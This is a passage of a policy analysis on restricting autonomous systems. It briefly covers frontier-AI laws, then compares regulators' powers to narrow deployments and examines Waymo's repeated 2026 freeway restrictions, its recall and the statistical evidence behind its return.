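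### Frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law authorizes a state agency to order a developer to narrow a deployment, and the states rely mainly on fines.

SB 53 gives California an indirect way to enforce restrictions, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. When a company's framework promises to limit access once a model reaches a certain level of risk, California can seek a fine if the company breaks that promise. However, the company writes the promise, and a vague one would be hard to enforce.

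The federal government had no law designed for restricting AI deployment when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An agency that has to use a law written for another purpose will probably set restrictions that fit that law better than they fit the risk.

The table compares the routes through which a regulator or manufacturer can narrow a system's use.

| Route | What triggers a restriction | How finely it can be cut | What ends it | Who checks |
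|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Unreasonable risk, or an imminent hazard for immediate action | Vehicles, places, roads, weather, hours, staff on board | Data that satisfy the department | The department |
| US vehicle recall | A safety defect, usually reported by the company | As finely as the company proposes | The company's final remedy | The company, with NHTSA able to step in afterwards |
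| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Failing the self-driving test, among other grounds | Locations and circumstances | A new variation of the authorisation | The government |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules, or a serious risk | From narrower instructions to a recall | Correcting the breach or the risk | National authorities, or the Commission for general-purpose models |
| FDA | A serious danger to health | Mainly by condition, patient group or equipment | New clearance, or agreed tests for some changes | The FDA, or the company under an accepted plan |

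Legislators have generally put more work into the third column than the fourth. Only the FDA's plans routinely specify the evidence needed for a later change before anyone requests that change.

### Do targeted powers replace inaction or suspension?

The California DMV wanted targeted powers for incidents that "do not require a full suspension of the permit" (*Notice of Proposed Action*). A regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to act on anything short of a disaster. Companies may also be more candid when an honest report is likely to get them barred from one type of road instead of shut down entirely.

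The opposing worry is that officials may choose a restriction because it is easier than closing the service. They can announce firm action, the company keeps most of its revenue, and nobody has to defend shutting down something popular. If the fault is more general than it first appeared, the public remains exposed to it.

The disagreement depends on whether a regulator would restrict the most dangerous companies instead of suspending them. If it would, targeted powers can increase total harm even while improving its response to most incidents. In an invented example, a regulator that can only suspend permits deals with incidents at ten companies. It suspends two, which then cause no harm, and does nothing about the other eight, which cause 10 units of harm each, or 80 in total. If the regulator could also impose restrictions that cut a company's harm from 10 units to 4, it would restrict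 six of the eight companies it would have left alone, but also one of the two it would have suspended. Total harm would fall to 48. But if that last company were ten times as dangerous as the others, it would cause 40 units of harm under the restriction, and the total would rise to 84.

Cruise is the closest real test, and both sides can cite it. The department had no power to restrict Cruise, but that did not push it to suspend the company, and without the voluntary cut it might well have done nothing. But the department accepted a halved fleet from a company whose cars had blocked emergency crews, and the serious crash followed within weeks. Still, little that anyone knew in August pointed to that failure, so it is hard to argue that a suspension was clearly warranted at the time.

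The case for suspension became much stronger once the department doubted Cruise's account of the crash, because a restriction depends on the company's own data. California's rules allow immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information. The department should normally use that power when it applies, even if a narrower restriction looks sufficient based on the company's data.

For other cases, legislators could require the regulator to publish why it chose a restriction over a suspension and what event would change its decision. California requires the department to decide that a suspension isn't needed, but the section on restrictions doesn't require it to explain that decision to the public. The rules may change again soon. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge them in court, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps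 in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal work on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

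## Waymo on freeways in 2026, from restriction to return to restriction

Waymo took its cars off freeways three times in 2026, mainly because they kept driving into ramps and lanes that road crews had closed. It imposed the first two restrictions itself, and the third began on the day California ordered one. Waymo had to describe the first two in its filings for federal recall 26E035. Those filings are more reliable than press reports about what happened and when, because the company has a legal duty to report accurately.

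### Sixteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Police1 reported at the time that passengers could travel 45 miles along US 101, from near San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport. A year later the service covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The details of the spring events in the table come from the updated recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA on July 2. The November dates come from the California DMV, as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

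| Incursions | Cars | How the cars got in | Start of the restriction | What Waymo changed before returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, Phoenix | 1, then 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones | After a safety committee began meeting on April 20 | Operations, including better awareness of freeway closures |
| May 18, Bay Area | 7 | Drove between the cones that closed off the next lane | May 19 | Driving software, closure information and remote assistance |
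| November 5, US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active construction closure | November 11 | Had not returned by November 30 |

The April restriction is the hardest to assess because Waymo did not specify which freeways it covered or when it ended. Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways on May 18, so any restriction there lasted less than a month.

After the second restriction, Waymo's safety board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 driving systems, all capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25, and finished updating its driverless cars on June 29. Public freeway rides began returning on July 29. In *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix*, Alvarez (2026) called this the end of a six-week pause. Six weeks is roughly the time since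 the recall, but riders had been without freeway rides since May 19, or about ten weeks.

The incursions came in groups partly because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. When three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame in November, whatever misled the first probably misled the others. A company can limit repeat incursions by closing the road to the rest of its fleet as soon as one car makes the mistake, provided that car or a remote assistant detects it. The June changes included better ways to keep cars out of planned work zones and more remote assistance for cars already inside one. They did not keep the second and third cars out of the Burlingame closure, although the three may have arrived too close together for anyone to react.

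### Why Waymo closed all freeways

The failures all happened at work zones, which make up a small part of any freeway network. Banning the cars only from work zones would have preserved most of the service, but to obey the ban they would have had to recognise work zones, which was one of the things they had failed to do.

The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could instead have closed a freeway on its map whenever the road authority had scheduled work there, with a few miles' margin on each side. This would probably have prevented the six April incursions if the schedules were accurate. Whether it would have prevented the seven in May is less clear, because Waymo did not report whether those closures were on any schedule.

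A time-based ban would have been easier to enforce but would have missed more events. A weekend freeway ban would have prevented all the Phoenix events, which fell on Saturday, April 11, and Sunday, April 19. It would have missed the Bay Area events, which fell on a Monday, and the November closure, which was on a Thursday.

Waymo was therefore right to take its driverless cars off all freeways in May. The restriction was simple to enforce because freeways are fixed on a map, and there is no public report of a driverless Waymo on a freeway while it was in force. Apart from lost rides, the main drawback was that Waymo also stopped collecting driverless data on open freeways.

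In November, California also banned Waymo from freeways as a whole, partly because of an incident that a ban on work zones would not have covered. On November 6, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police cars running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all lanes, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

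Waymo was less consistent about when to restrict. In April, its committee began to meet nine days after the first incursion, and by then five more cars had made the same mistake. In May, Waymo stopped freeway driving the day after the incursions. In November, it continued freeway service for six days after three cars entered the closure on US 101. If it had decided in July to suspend freeway service again after any new incursion, it might have stopped before the traffic break on November 6.

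### What the two repairs covered

The April repair was narrow, improving how the fleet learned about closures and responded to them after six cars had missed signs at closed ramps. In May, the cars entered the construction zone from a neighbouring lane that was open to traffic. According to the recall report, the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about ramps would not have corrected either fault.

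The priority problem may plausibly result from freeway speeds. A car that brakes gently from 65 mph needs about 155 metres to stop, compared with 62 metres from 40 mph. If a lorry ahead slows suddenly, the software may treat swerving into a gap between cones as safer than braking. But the filing doesn't identify the hazards the cars were avoiding. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that people had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for self-driving cars. Freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians, but a car that meets something unusual there has less time to respond and often nowhere safe to stop.

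The June repair was much broader. The new software was meant to recognise freeway work zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it detected a possible one. The three cars that entered the US 101 closure in November therefore failed at a task the repair was designed for. The next repair depends heavily on whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway, but neither the DMV nor Waymo explained which happened in its statement.

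Waymo's repair may not have covered the situation the car met at the traffic break. According to the filing, the improved response to emergency vehicles applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a car on an open stretch of Interstate 280 would have had no reason to detect one. Waymo had some warning that its problem with emergency vehicles might be wider. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a May 19 post in which a passenger wrote that his Waymo had "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it describes a failure to respond properly to police, which does not depend on recognising a work zone, as well as a failure to avoid cones, which does.

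### The evidence behind the June return

Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the new software, but most of the testing would have taken place before June 16. In the four weeks between the restriction and that date, engineers could have replayed recordings of 13 incursions in simulation, staged similar closures on a test track, and driven the new software past real work zones with a person at the wheel. Waymo has published no results from any such tests, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they were.

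Federal officials also had little information. The first version of the recall report, which Waymo submitted to NHTSA on June 17, described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". NHTSA's reply of the same day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before. Waymo submitted a fuller description on July 2, a week after its cars had started returning to freeways. Both versions leave the description of the cause blank, so the only explanation on the federal record is the short account of what the software did wrong.

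The nine days also matter less than the five weeks that followed. Waymo drove on freeways from June 25 but did not offer public rides until July 29. It did not report how far the cars drove in that period or whether they carried employees or safety drivers. Keeping public riders out of the cars was still sensible because it put fewer people at risk while the company collected data.

Waymo then reopened freeways to the public one metropolitan area at a time. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes the company as saying it resumed operations across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". So the first public step included the conditions in which the cars had failed. A flight-test team would more likely have cleared freeways with no scheduled work first, then simple closures in daylight, and finally complicated closures at night. Phoenix was also a questionable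 place to start, because the cars there had failed at closed ramps, while the failure that the new software was mainly meant to correct had happened in the Bay Area.

### How many freeway miles would have been enough

Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage. Its safety hub compares crash rates only on surface streets because, Waymo says, its freeway miles are still too limited for a comparison. It plans to report freeways and surface streets separately once it has enough freeway miles.

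Waymo's freeway mileage cannot exceed its total mileage. Its hub listed 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June, and an earlier version listed 220.6 million through the end of March. The fleet therefore drove about 50.7 million miles in the quarter, or 3.9 million a week. The calculations below assume, for illustration, that a tenth of those miles, or 390,000 a week, are on freeways when the cars are allowed to use them.

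If a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its event rate is below 3/*n* per mile. The table applies this rule to three possible targets for freeway crash rates, using the hub's surface-street rates as stand-ins.

| Target for Waymo's freeway driving | Rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 390,000 miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on surface streets | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 weeks |
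| Fewer injury crashes than Waymo has on surface streets | 0.67 | 4.5 million | 11 to 12 weeks |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have on surface streets | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 37 weeks |

Between June 25 and July 29, the fleet could have driven at most about 1.9 million freeway miles at this pace, and probably far fewer without public riders. That would be enough only for the first target, which is also the easiest because human drivers generally have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets. If their freeway rate were half the surface-street rate, the first and third targets would require twice the distance.

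Testing whether the repair kept cars out of work zones requires counting incursions rather than crashes. The freeway mileage is missing, but calendar time can replace it if the fleet drove about as much on freeways each week before and after the repair. In roughly six months of public freeway service before May 19, Waymo reported incursions on three days, an average of one day every two months. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about six months without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that the repair had reduced incursions at all. Even if the repair had done nothing, there was a 57% chance of no incursions from June 25 to July 29.

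A different baseline gives a more favourable result. All three days fell between April 11 and May 18, and at that rate a useless repair would have had only about a 6% chance of going five weeks without another failure. But starting the count on the day of the first failure exaggerates the rate, and Waymo's freeway driving in those five weeks was probably lighter than usual. The best baseline lies between the two. Waymo could have calculated it from its own mileage and a count of the work zones its cars had passed.

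### Where the freeway trips went

Waymo kept operating on surface streets during each full restriction, so a trip that would have used a freeway either took surface streets instead or didn't happen in a Waymo. The hub lists injury-crash rates per million miles on those streets for four of the five areas that had freeway service.

| Area | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 |
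| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 |

Waymo's cars average about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, but there is no comparable figure for freeways. If the freeway rate is lower, moving a trip to a street route of the same length increases the expected number of injury crashes. The move could still reduce expected harm, because a crash at 65 mph is usually worse than one at 25 mph.

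The effect was probably small either way. If a tenth of the fleet's miles moved to surface streets for the ten weeks from May 19, that added about 4 million miles there and, at Waymo's average rate, two or three injury crashes. Some of these would have replaced crashes on freeways. Street routes also take longer, and empty cars added to the traffic there, since nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

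Riders who switched from Waymo may have faced more danger than those who stayed. Gizmodo reported that some riders said they had switched to services such as Uber, whose human drivers could still use the freeways. If human drivers have a third as many injury crashes per mile on freeways as on surface streets, an Uber on the freeway would still be nearly twice as likely per mile to have one as a Waymo on city streets. Nobody has published how many riders switched. Hubbard reports a sluggish summer for Waymo in California, followed by a record September with more than 1.5 million rides. Riders may have left while Waymo was off the freeways and returned afterwards, but an ordinary seasonal dip could also explain the pattern.

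### Isolated incidents or a recurring hazard

Waymo called the November events "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports, and said its cars' encounters with the US 101 work zone involved no injuries or collisions. The recall report mentions none in the 13 spring incursions either. The company also points to its overall record, which includes about three crashes with serious injuries on surface streets, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

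Waymo also deserves some credit for restricting freeway driving in April and May without an order, and for extending California's restriction in November to every other market where it offered freeway rides. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the company made the November extension to evaluate its performance. But Waymo's language has been milder than the events warranted. In June, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* quoted the company as saying it had found "an area of improvement", when its own filing described cars driving at speed through construction zones.

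Sixteen incursions without an injury are too few to show that the risk is low. The chance of injuring someone in the next one could still be as high as about one in six. The true upper limit is higher, because cars that follow one another into the same closure don't provide independent evidence. The figures for surface streets can't resolve this uncertainty, because they include almost nothing about road crews working on foot beside fast traffic.

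The California DMV issued its order mainly because similar incidents had recurred, using powers it had gained in April. Its spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after similar ones in May. The department therefore had reason to doubt both the repair and Waymo's judgement that it was sufficient.

Recurrence alone doesn't prove that the June repair failed. If November 5 was the only day with an incursion in the 133 days after the return on June 25, the record is consistent with both a useless repair and a mostly effective one. At the old rate of one such day every two months, there would have been about a 36% chance of seeing one or none in that period even if the repair did nothing. If the repair prevented three quarters of incursions, there would still have been about a 42% chance of at least one such day. Waymo could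 help distinguish these possibilities by publishing how many work zones its cars passed correctly over the summer.

The department still had the stronger case for a restriction. It only needed to show that the remaining danger was serious and that nobody could say how large it was, even if the repair had helped. Construction workers were the most exposed, and they had not chosen to use the service. The order was also far less disruptive than a suspension would have been, because Waymo could keep its city service.

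### Since November 11

The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA. It appears to allow tests with a person at the wheel, and Waymo told ABC News that it was continuing freeway testing with trained specialists in the driver's seat. Waymo can therefore still collect much of the evidence it would otherwise lose.

Potter reports that before the department reopens freeways to Waymo, it wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. This requirement is broader than the June recall, which covered only construction zones, and would cover a traffic break. But the department has set no date, mileage or acceptable failure rate, so Waymo doesn't know how much evidence will be enough.

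Waymo was still off freeways on November 30, according to Planetizen. Earlier that month, the company had said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway operations, Claims Journal reports.
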